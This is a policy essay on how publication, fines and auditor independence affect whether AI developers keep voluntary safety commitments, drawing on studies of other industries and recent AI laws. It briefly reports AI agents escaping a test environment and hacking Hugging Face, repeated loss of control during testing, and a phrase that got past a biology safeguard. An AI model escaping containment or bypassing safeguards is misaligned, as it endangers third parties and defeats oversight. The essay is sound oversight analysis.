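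Robertson's method assumes that publishing some results has no effect on the others. If factories neglected the unpublished issues to look good on the published ones, publication would seem more useful than it was. *Public Disclosure of Supplier Labor Standards* (Li, Kuruvilla and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 5,330 assessments made between 2015 and 2020 under the same programme and its sister programmes abroad. It found that factories improved on the unpublished standards too. Publication had a larger effect where the media reported on a factory's failures, while openness by the big clothing brands made no significant difference.

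Together, the three industries provide decent evidence that publication improves compliance, often by a tenth to a third. But in all of them the government set the standards or made inspection compulsory. AI developers choose their own promises and can withdraw them, and nobody has measured the effect of publication under those conditions.

### What to publish and what to hold back

The most serious objection to publication is that a report explaining how to get past a safeguard also teaches people to do it. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness about security could undermine it. They reply that at least one company earned each of the points for protecting model weights, so the others could probably say more than they do.

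Separating the technical detail from the conclusion resolves much of the disagreement. In the safety case example, the auditor found a phrase that got past the biology safeguard. The public doesn't need to know the phrase. It is enough to publish that the developer failed to keep its safety case accurate, left a monitoring post empty and lost some user reports, which wouldn't help anyone make a pathogen.

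Some conclusions are dangerous in themselves, though. A malicious user who reads that a model's biology safeguard does not work learns that the model is worth trying. Researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often wait to publish until the maker has fixed them, and an auditor could do the same. The developer and the auditor should agree on a deadline in advance, or the repair could go on indefinitely. Waiting doesn't help if the developer has already released the model's weights for anyone to download, because it can't repair copies on other people's computers.

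Somebody also has to decide which passages are dangerous. A company has an incentive to classify embarrassing findings that way, and in 2026 developers and evaluators still disagreed about who should make the final decision. An opinion column in India's Financial Express suggests giving it to an independent reviewer with security expertise. The company could correct errors and point out risks, but the published version would always include the auditor's conclusion, the reasons for any cuts, and a note of any serious disagreement. The reviewer would need access to the full report, so one more outsider could leak it.

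Trade secrets are easier to protect. A competitor gains nothing from learning that a developer skipped its threat-model review in the third quarter. It might gain from a finding about an unannounced model, but the auditor can withhold that finding until the model is released. Findings about training methods are harder to handle, because even a short explanation of what went wrong may reveal how the company works.

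Companies also worry that staff will be more guarded if the results are public. Advocates of publication can answer that the auditor need only publish the verdict and can keep the interviews confidential. That protects individual engineers, but they may still hold back to spare their employer a public failure. The auditor may also soften the verdict, as INPO's evaluators did when their reports went to the whole industry. The evidence from water, mines and factories is little help here because inspectors there can test a water sample, count injuries or try a fire door, while AI auditors rely more on what engineers choose to tell them.

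The remaining objection is that companies will buy narrower audits if they know everyone will see the results. A developer could leave its weakest controls out of the audit, or reword a promise it expects to break. Baker and colleagues cite earlier research that found similar behaviour among water suppliers, some of which timed or chose their samples to avoid recording a violation. Cambodian factories had less room to narrow their audits, because the programme wrote the questions and exporters had to take part.

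Advocates reply that the report should list what the auditor did not examine, so readers can see how narrow the audit was. Readers could also compare the report with the previous year's and ask why a control no longer appears. That comparison works only if the company publishes in both years and enough people care to make it. A common minimum scope would be more reliable, and the Accord companies could include one in the standards they have promised for January 2027.

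## The view that breaches must carry penalties

The water suppliers and mine owners that broke fewer rules once they had to publish their violations also faced fines for them. A voluntary promise normally carries no fine. Advocates of penalties want to add one, because a company that gains enough from breaking a promise can put up with an unhappy board, a second audit and a week of bad press.

### How large a penalty has to be

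In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated breaking a rule as a gamble, much as in the audit-cost example. A company that cares only about money keeps its promise when the expected penalty, *p* × *f*, is greater than *g*, its gain from breaking the promise. Here *f* is the penalty and *p* is the chance of having to pay it.

The developer in that example saves $4 million a year by breaking its promise, and its auditor has a 60% chance of noticing. If every breach the auditor notices leads to a fine, the fine has to exceed $6.7 million to make the breach unprofitable, the same threshold as for the cost of extra testing. But a legislature can raise a fine more easily than an auditor can raise the price of testing.

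The fine must be larger if the auditor sometimes makes mistakes. If the auditor wrongly accuses a compliant developer 5% of the time, keeping the promise reduces the chance of a fine from 60% to 5%, not to zero. The fine then has to exceed about $7.3 million (4 ÷ 0.55), and a compliant developer expects to lose about $0.4 million a year to false accusations.

The chance that a breach is penalized, *p*, is much smaller than the chance that the auditor notices it, because someone with the power to punish the breach must learn of it, decide to act, and succeed. If the finding reaches such a person half the time, and half of those cases end in a penalty, *p* falls to 15% and the penalty has to exceed about $27 million. If only the board reads the report and keeps it to itself, *p* is close to zero and no realistic fine would be large enough to deter a breach. On this view, a private audit report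 therefore has to reach someone who can enforce a penalty.

Becker's formula implies that a government can save money by inspecting rarely and fining heavily. Under the formula, a 6% chance of losing $67 million deters as well as a 60% chance of losing $6.7 million. Rare, heavy fines work badly for a start-up, which cannot pay more than it owns and may expect to fail anyway if a competitor releases first. The approach also assumes that the people who decide will bear the cost, but a manager who skipped a safeguard may have sold her shares and left before the fine arrives.

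### Who joins when nobody enforces the promise

When a group of companies makes a promise together, outsiders tend to give all of them credit for it, but only those that keep it bear the burden. King and Lenox describe two resulting problems in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. A company with a bad record can join to hide it (adverse selection), and a company that has joined can do less than it promised (moral hazard).

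Companies with the most to hide also gain the most from joining the scheme. Membership makes it harder for outsiders to tell them from better companies, and after an accident any member can argue that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent.

There is a reasonable argument that voluntary programs can work without penalties. Members can shame each other at meetings, absorb new values and copy better methods. The worst performers might improve fastest, because they have the most to learn. King and Lenox studied the American chemical industry to find out whether this argument or the case for penalties was right.

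### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

American chemical companies created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's trade association made the programme a condition of membership.

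The programme's six codes contained over 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets, much as AI developers do in their safety frameworks. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices.

Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one. A member of its board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

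King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions reports that manufacturers file with the EPA. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in its part of the industry. In 1990, 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care.

Dirtier companies were more likely to be members than cleaner ones of similar size. Large and well-known companies were also more likely to be members because they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation, so not every member was hiding something.

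Members improved no faster than non-members, and perhaps more slowly. After 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by less than two. But King and Lenox found no significant effect when they looked only at how a company's performance relative to similar plants changed as it joined or left. Few companies joined or left after 1990, so this test could easily have missed an effect.

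The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in those years. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies that had stayed out, which then had to improve. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

The codes cover more than emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) cites research that found fewer accidents at members' plants than at others between 1988 and 2001. So a programme without penalties may have done some good where companies had their own reasons to act, since an explosion damages the owner's plant as well as the neighbourhood.

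### Adding an auditor but no fine

Critics had complained for years that no independent party checked the members. In 1992, campaigners from the Public Interest Research Group called 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required members to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996. When the campaigners repeated the survey in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

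From 2005, the association required every member to have an outside firm certify its management system and to renew the certificate every three years. If audits were enough, members should then have started to improve faster than non-members.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions from 821 plants, some in the programme and some outside it, between 1996 and 2010. On average, certification made no detectable difference to emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison across 1,136 plants owned by 566 companies and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

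Certification may still have had a modest effect that these studies could not detect, especially on accidents, which are rare. The certifiers also examined how companies managed safety and pollution, so a plant could improve its paperwork and still emit as much as before. In an earlier version of the accident study, Li and colleagues suggest that all plants, certified or not, already had good reasons to prevent accidents.

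That explanation works less well for pollution, which mostly harms people outside the company. Pollution is also the closer comparison for AI safeguards against misuse. Certification made no visible difference to pollution either, which is evidence against the view that audits are enough. It is weaker evidence for fines, because the studies tested what happened when the industry added an auditor and did not test fines.

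Penalties need not come from a government. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied companies in China certified to international management standards. How fully the companies complied in practice depended partly on how closely their customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected from those customers. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which draws on King's research, concludes that effective programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members. Many also use outside auditors. INPO, which was backed by the nuclear regulator, is one example.

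### When companies police themselves

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when companies that commit to policing themselves actually do it. They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. The plants made their commitments under an EPA policy that reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations.

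Plants were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely when they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions. A plausible explanation is that a company that volunteers usually intends to comply, and regular inspection keeps it compliant. A company that signs to escape a threat has already achieved its aim by signing.

Plants with a poor record were also significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement. They did not assign plants to these conditions at random, so the volunteers may simply have been better run. If the same pattern holds for the White House Accord, the signatories to watch are any that signed mainly to prevent regulation or had already broken promises.

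The EPA's policy also offers a way to have penalties without discouraging private audits. A company that discovers a violation through its own audit, reports it promptly and corrects it can avoid the punitive part of the fine, though the agency can still recover what the company saved by breaking the rule. If an AI law worked this way, a board with a bad audit report would have a reason to disclose it rather than hide it to avoid a penalty.

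### What the law adds to developers' promises

Most of the new AI laws penalise developers for breaking their promises, but few require anyone to check whether they have kept them:

| Source of the duty | Who must have an audit | Who sees the audit | Maximum cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, yearly from 2028 | State officials see a redacted report, the public a summary | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
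| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | No audit required | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | No audit required | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Nobody on a fixed schedule, but the European Commission can examine a model | The Commission | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's consumer-protection law | Nobody | No audit required | $2,500 per violation, plus other court orders |
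| White House Accord | The six signatories | The board committee | No legal penalty |

In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law as closely following those of California and New York, with the audit as one of its main additions. Latham & Watkins (2026) calls the audit a compliance audit. According to MS Law Group's description of the bill before it became law, the auditor must judge whether the company follows its own framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps.

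The Illinois audit is less private than the Accord's. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that the law requires companies to publish the results. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the developer must keep the audit report for as long as the model exists and for five years afterward. But only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, and the bill's summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) confirms that it gives private citizens no right to sue.

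The Illinois fines look small compared with the developer's savings in the worked example. Even if the Attorney General punished every breach the auditor noticed, a $1 million fine would cost the developer $0.6 million on average, while the breach saves it $4 million. If the Attorney General could count the breach as three violations and charge the higher rate for the second and third, the fines would total $7 million and cost the developer $4.2 million on average, just enough to deter it. At California's flat rate of $1 million, the breach would have to count as seven violations to have the same effect.

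An audit under the Accord might one day satisfy Illinois law. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the state must list federal laws, regulations or guidance at least as strict as its own rules, including those on independent audits. The Accord presumably does not qualify now, because it creates no federal requirement.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids them to make misleading statements about their compliance. It doesn't require outside checks, so the state depends on whistleblowers, incident reports and campaigners to find breaches. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". The two sides disagreed about which safeguards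 OpenAI's framework required once the company had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. An auditor would have found the wording just as difficult, but could have asked the people who wrote it what they meant.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has tried to make detection more likely. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that he planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

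Two other Californian proposals concern the auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state approve private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary but would help a developer defend itself in court if its model injured someone. A developer that lost its certificate would lose that protection, so the penalty for a breach would be greater exposure to lawsuits. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let people report auditors' misconduct. Neither version would require a frontier developer to buy an audit of its safety framework.

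The EU's fines can be much larger. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models since August 2026, and it can appoint independent experts to examine a model. The Act also imposes duties on makers of the most capable models, such as testing them and reducing serious risks, so the Commission does not have to rely on companies' voluntary commitments. How much this deters companies depends on how often the Commission acts, and there is little record yet to judge by.

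### California's suit against OpenAI

A company can also face legal action for a broken promise under laws that aren't specific to AI. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can fine one for breaking a settlement. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over claims that it had broken a 2012 settlement about its privacy promises. Similarly, an AI developer that announced it had passed an audit it had failed would be making a false claim, even if no law required the audit.

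On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over a July attack in which its AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint cites OpenAI's reports that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

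California makes two claims against OpenAI, both under laws older and broader than SB 53. It accuses the company of unfair competition, partly for allegedly misleading people about how safely it builds and tests models. It also calls OpenAI's testing a public nuisance, a claim that doesn't depend on what the company promised. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI also objects that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on either claim.

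California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted the 80 incidents as one violation each, the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would owe a total of $400,000. But courts can count violations differently. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

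The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. By Becker's formula, that alone could not deter a breach, because a company with a 60% chance of having to give back its gain still keeps 40% of it on average. The state has to add something, such as a fine or an order to change how the company tests its models. Such an order could cost OpenAI far more than the fines if it delayed a release.

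### Promising less

A deception claim cannot penalize a company for breaking its word if the company promised nothing. Laws like SB 53 have the same weakness, because they punish companies for breaking rules the companies wrote. A developer can be fined for breaking one of ten demanding promises, but not for making only five easy promises and keeping them all.

Let *c* be the yearly cost of keeping a promise and *r* the cost of rewriting it, mostly in lost reputation. The company keeps the promise only if *c* is less than both *p* × *f* and *r*. With *c* at $4 million and *r* at $1 million, the company rewrites the promise however large the fine is. Rewriting costs less than leaving a scheme altogether, since the company still has a framework to show people.

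Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-known case of a developer changing a major commitment. In the original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

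Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while the others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may become less safe. It had hoped in 2023 that governments would follow with rules for all developers, but they mostly had not. It also said tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that no company could put some of the strongest safeguards in place alone. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments.

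Critics thought Anthropic had given up the most important part of the policy. Chris Painter of METR told Time magazine he worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. The newsletter Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

There is no good evidence that fear of fines caused the change. SB 53 had been in force for less than two months, and Anthropic mainly cited competition and the difficulty of the task. So companies may weaken their promises even without penalties. But Anthropic dropped the pledge when keeping it was becoming more likely to be expensive, and a fine for breaking it would have added to the expense of having made it.

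The change matters to a compliance auditor because a developer that kept training without adequate safeguards could fail an audit against the old policy but pass one against the new. SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This requirement raises *r* a little, because critics hear about the change, but it doesn't stop the developer from making it. A developer could bind itself more tightly by promising that changes will take effect only after a year, or only for models it has not yet begun to train.

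### A legal minimum

Advocates of penalties reply that the law can set a minimum that no company can change. A developer could still promise more, but it could not avoid a fine by promising less.

The American state laws set only a partial minimum. They list subjects that a framework must cover, such as how the company assesses catastrophic risks and protects its models from theft, but leave most of the standards to the company. A developer in Illinois can't delete its section on cybersecurity, but can weaken it. The EU comes closer to a full minimum because its AI Act requires the makers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks, whatever they promise in their own policies.

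A legal minimum also has drawbacks. Legislators know less about the models than developers do, and a rule that suits this year's models may be useless or harmful for next year's. Some companies may also treat the minimum as all they need to do. These problems are milder for rules about procedure, such as how soon a company must report an accident, than for rules about how much danger is acceptable.

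The law could also punish only breaches of the minimum and rely on publicity and customer pressure to enforce anything a company promises beyond it. Ambitious developers would then have less reason to cut back their promises. One candidate for the minimum, suggested by the 2026 break-outs, is a rule that developers must keep any model capable of breaking into computers isolated during testing. An auditor could check the isolation by trying to break out of the test environment.

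## Whether an auditor paid by the company reports truthfully

An auditor who breaks out of a developer's test environment still has to report it, and the developer chose the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next year. In the examples so far, auditors missed failures only because of bad luck or small samples. An auditor might also see a failure and leave it out, or describe it so mildly that nobody acts on it.

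All four views of why companies comply assume that auditors rarely pass a safeguard that doesn't work. Directors won't order a repair if the auditor wrongly tells them the safeguard works. If the company publishes the false pass, it misleads the public as well as the board. The company can't be fined for a breach that nobody records, and heavier fines make a lenient auditor more valuable to it.

Leniency also weakens the effect of audit costs. In the earlier example, the threat of three repeat audits made complying slightly cheaper than breaking the promise. If the auditor reports only half of the breaches they notice, the average cost of breaking the promise falls from $6.5 million to $4.25 million (2 + 0.3 × 7.5), while complying still costs $6 million.

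### What honesty costs an auditor

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $0.4 million a year from a developer and expects to keep it as a client for five years, so the client is worth $2 million. If an unfavorable report raises the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, reporting truthfully costs the auditor $1 million on average. If the auditor would lose $20 million of other business if a false report came to light, a false favorable report is more profitable than a truthful one whenever the chance of exposure is below 5%.

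Keeping an audit report private lowers the chance that a lenient auditor is caught. Journalists and rival auditors can compare a published report with what later happens at the company, but they can't check a report they never see. A private report may still come out if an employee leaks it or a court demands it after an accident. But many broken safety promises will never cause an accident, so an auditor could overlook a lot of them before anyone asked questions.

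An auditor has more to lose by reporting honestly when it also sells the client other services. If the auditor also earns $1.6 million a year from advising the developer, the client is worth $10 million to it, and an unfavorable report costs it $5 million on average. Leniency is now more profitable unless the chance of exposure is above 25%.

Many auditors would report the truth even if it hurt them, but a company that picks its own auditor can avoid hiring them. An auditor could also be too harsh, because if a failed audit leads to three more and the same firm does them, that firm profits from finding failures. The developer can guard against this by giving the extra audits to another firm, but that also lets it look for a more lenient one.

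### Reputation when reports are secret

Auditors usually argue that they have a reputation to protect, since companies have little reason to pay for an opinion that nobody believes. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, collapsed in 2002 after failures in its audits of Enron came to light. But the risk to its reputation had not prevented those failures, and they were easier to discover because Enron's accounts and bankruptcy were public.

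When reports are secret, an auditor's clients know best how strict the auditor is. Executives can ask each other which firms are easy to work with, so an auditor may become known for leniency among companies that want an easy pass, while the public knows nothing about it. A reputation for strictness can spread the same way, but only if clients want a strict auditor. A board that fears an accident might want one, and so might an insurer that reads the report and would have to pay for the damage.

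### The experiment in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test what happens when companies no longer choose and pay their auditors.

Since 1996, the state's High Court had required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The scheme already had safeguards. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike off those who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

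The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, but doing one properly at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly $800. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of the plants at random and, for two years, assigned each one a random auditor, whom they paid from a central fund. Engineering colleges that never audited these plants repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning. Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 in the first year. In the second year, the fee ranged from $700 to $1,050, depending on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The other plants went on hiring and paying their own auditors.

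Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants that had hired their own auditors. Auditors at these plants had reported that 7% of readings for dust in the chimney gases were above the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% were.

| Measurement | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
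| Colleges' dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The cluster just below the limit suggests that auditors made up numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, though the dust readings show that some auditors still made up numbers.

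Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them. The same firms therefore reported more honestly when the client could not replace them, so the improvement was not simply due to the new rules attracting more honest firms.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they did not randomly assign the bonus on its own. They also think the changes depend on each other. For example, a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings, and an auditor who needs to be rehired would still profit from a reputation for leniency.

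### Independence without publication

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants with assigned auditors polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. The improvement came mainly from cleaner wastewater, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also made the difference look larger. The difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

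The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts and many of them stayed above the limits. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished plants. It seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its power when a reading was slightly over the limit, but it did so more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit.

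In both groups the auditors reported to the plant and the regulator, not to the public. The experiment therefore shows that making auditors more independent can make them much more truthful even if the public never reads their reports. It does not show that truthful private reports are enough, because these reports went to a regulator that had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study. Nobody has run a similar experiment in which only a board reads the report.

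Publishing an auditor's conclusions does not make the auditor independent. Credit ratings are an example, because anyone can read the ratings that companies pay for. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

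### What does not carry over to AI

The colleges could catch a false dust reading because they measured the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. There is no agreed way to measure how safe an AI model is. If a second evaluator gets past a safeguard that the first judged sound, the first may have been lenient, less skilled or unlucky. Paying evaluators for agreeing with the second evaluator would also encourage them to run the usual tests rather than unusual ones, which might find more problems.

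Compliance findings are easier to recheck. In the safety case example, a second auditor could count how many of the same user reports reached the monitors and ask whether one of the monitors had left. If the first auditor had wrongly recorded that both posts were filled, they would have to explain the error.

Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical paper by Rahman that suggests another way to test an auditor: secretly change something and see whether the auditor reports it. At an AI developer, someone the board trusts could plant a few fake user reports that never reach the monitors. An auditor who sampled them and reported no problem would be either careless or lenient, and the board would want to know either way. The planted fault must not weaken a real safeguard, and the few employees who know about it must keep it secret.

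AI auditors can also be lenient without writing anything false, by agreeing to examine very little. *Outsider Oversight*, a paper on audits of algorithms, warns that the standards and scope of such audits may be unclear. Gujarat's auditors, by contrast, had a fixed list of pollutants to measure.

Gujarat also had enough auditors to make a lottery worthwhile, with 42 firms auditing plants in the first year of the study. Far fewer organisations can judge the most capable AI models, and some of them need developers' permission for their other research, so if they upset a developer they can lose that permission as well as a fee. A lottery among three firms that all hope to work with the same developer would not achieve much.

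The law required Gujarat's plants to have an audit, but about three in ten filed no report in each year of the experiment, some because they claimed to be exempt. A developer that dislikes its assigned auditor can leave the White House Accord without breaking any law.

### Which factory inspectors find fewer problems

Clothing brands and other buyers often send private inspectors to check working conditions at their suppliers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2015) covers nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Inspectors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when a team member had visited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when the team was all men.

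Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014) adds that inspectors with more training in auditing found significantly more violations, but those with higher academic qualifications did not. This is a warning for AI developers, who might be tempted to hire brilliant researchers with no auditing experience.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat because the study compared inspectors' reports with each other rather than checking them against repeat inspections. Inspectors might find less on a second visit because the factory has fixed what they found on the first, and buyers might pay for audits mostly where they expect trouble. But the finding about who pays fits the Gujarat results. It also suggests that a bank or government agency that wants to use an AI model could commission the audit itself, which wouldn't require a central fund.

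### Possible remedies

The most direct remedy is to take both the choice of auditor and control over payment away from the company. A public agency could assign auditors, and developers could pay into a common fund that covers the fees. Each change is weak without the other, because a company that can still choose its auditor can pick a lenient one even if the fund pays, and an assigned auditor who has to collect the fee from the company may soften the report to get paid. If the developers control the fund, they could agree to keep its budget too small for thorough audits.

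An opinion column on AI oversight in Accounting Today calls for a pooled fund of this kind and for rules that prevent anyone with a stake in a favourable result from removing the examiner. It also calls for limits on people moving between the examiner's office and the companies it examines. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer next year has a reason to please it even if someone else pays the fee.

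Rotation, meaning a change of auditor every few years, limits how long an auditor and a company can stay friendly. But the next auditor also wants to be hired, so the incentive to please the company remains. Gujarat already had a three-year limit when 29% of readings were falsely reported as compliant. Rotation is also expensive if auditors need months to understand a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. Three former SEC chairmen supported compulsory rotation of financial auditors when the US Congress was writing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but Congress did not adopt it.

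The Act did restrict which other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit. A similar rule would matter for AI because the accounting firms and consultancies that might audit a developer also sell advice. A firm that helped write a developer's control framework would be auditing its own work, and might lose a consulting contract if it gave a negative report.

Accreditation is meant to keep out incompetent auditors and remove dishonest ones. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, says certification of AI auditors still needs development. In Gujarat, the regulator rarely had proof that a pollution auditor's report was false, so certification did little until someone began repeating the readings. An accrediting body for AI auditors would therefore need the power to see private reports and recheck some of the work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a body with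 similar powers over financial auditors. It decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and can fine them.

Independent audits cost more, but they can be worth the money. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that Gujarat's new rules cost about $1,300 per plant and reduced pollution by an amount worth about $7,300. Those figures depend on strong assumptions, and nobody can yet put a comparable value on a safer AI model.

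### Criticism of the Accord's auditor clause

The White House Accord includes none of these remedies. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose an auditor that suits it. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, classifies firms that a company contracts to audit its systems as "second-party" rather than third-party auditors.

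Desai, the head of the audit firm Schellman, objects that the Accord does not define who is qualified to do the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep their promise even if one hired a far more rigorous auditor than the other. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before the work starts, and independent reviews of auditors' work. She adds that neither technical evaluators nor professional auditors are automatically qualified to judge every part of an AI system.

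Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another commentary by an auditor, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both commentators work in the business they want regulated, and strict qualifications would shut out some of their competitors and might raise prices. But the point about undercutting is sound, since an honest auditor in Gujarat had to spend about $800 to do work that rivals sold for $480.

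Desai's proposals would make a conflict of interest easier to see, but the developer would still choose and pay its auditor. Disclosure also helps only the people who receive it. The developer's board can hire another firm if it learns that the auditor earns most of its income from the developer, but the public may never find out.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would go further than the Accord. According to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026), it would license outside experts to judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. This is an adequacy audit, in which a lenient conclusion is especially hard to disprove. The column in Accounting Today calls such experts a real improvement over nothing, but criticises the bill for letting the companies pay them directly.

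Auditors also need standards to apply, and the Accord companies are writing those themselves. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that industry-led standards lack credibility and undermine other efforts. If the standards due in January 2027 are weak, even an honest auditor could give a dangerous developer a clean report.

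## What audits of AI developers have shown so far

Illinois will not require an audit until 2028, and the Accord companies' auditors have not reported yet. For now, outsiders can learn only from audits that developers agreed to before audit standards existed. Few of these audits covered whether a company had kept its promises.

### The compliance audits that Anthropic and G42 promised

Neither Anthropic nor G42 appears to have named an auditor or published results from the yearly audits it promised. The audits may still have taken place, because promising to commission an audit does not commit a company to disclosing the results. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that contained the promise.

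Developers disclose security certificates more readily, but these don't show whether a company has kept its safety commitments. A certificate for the international standard ISO 27001, for example, shows that an outside firm has examined how a company protects its information. The certifier checks the company against that standard rather than the company's own safety framework, so a developer could hold the certificate without running any of the tests for dangerous capabilities it had promised.

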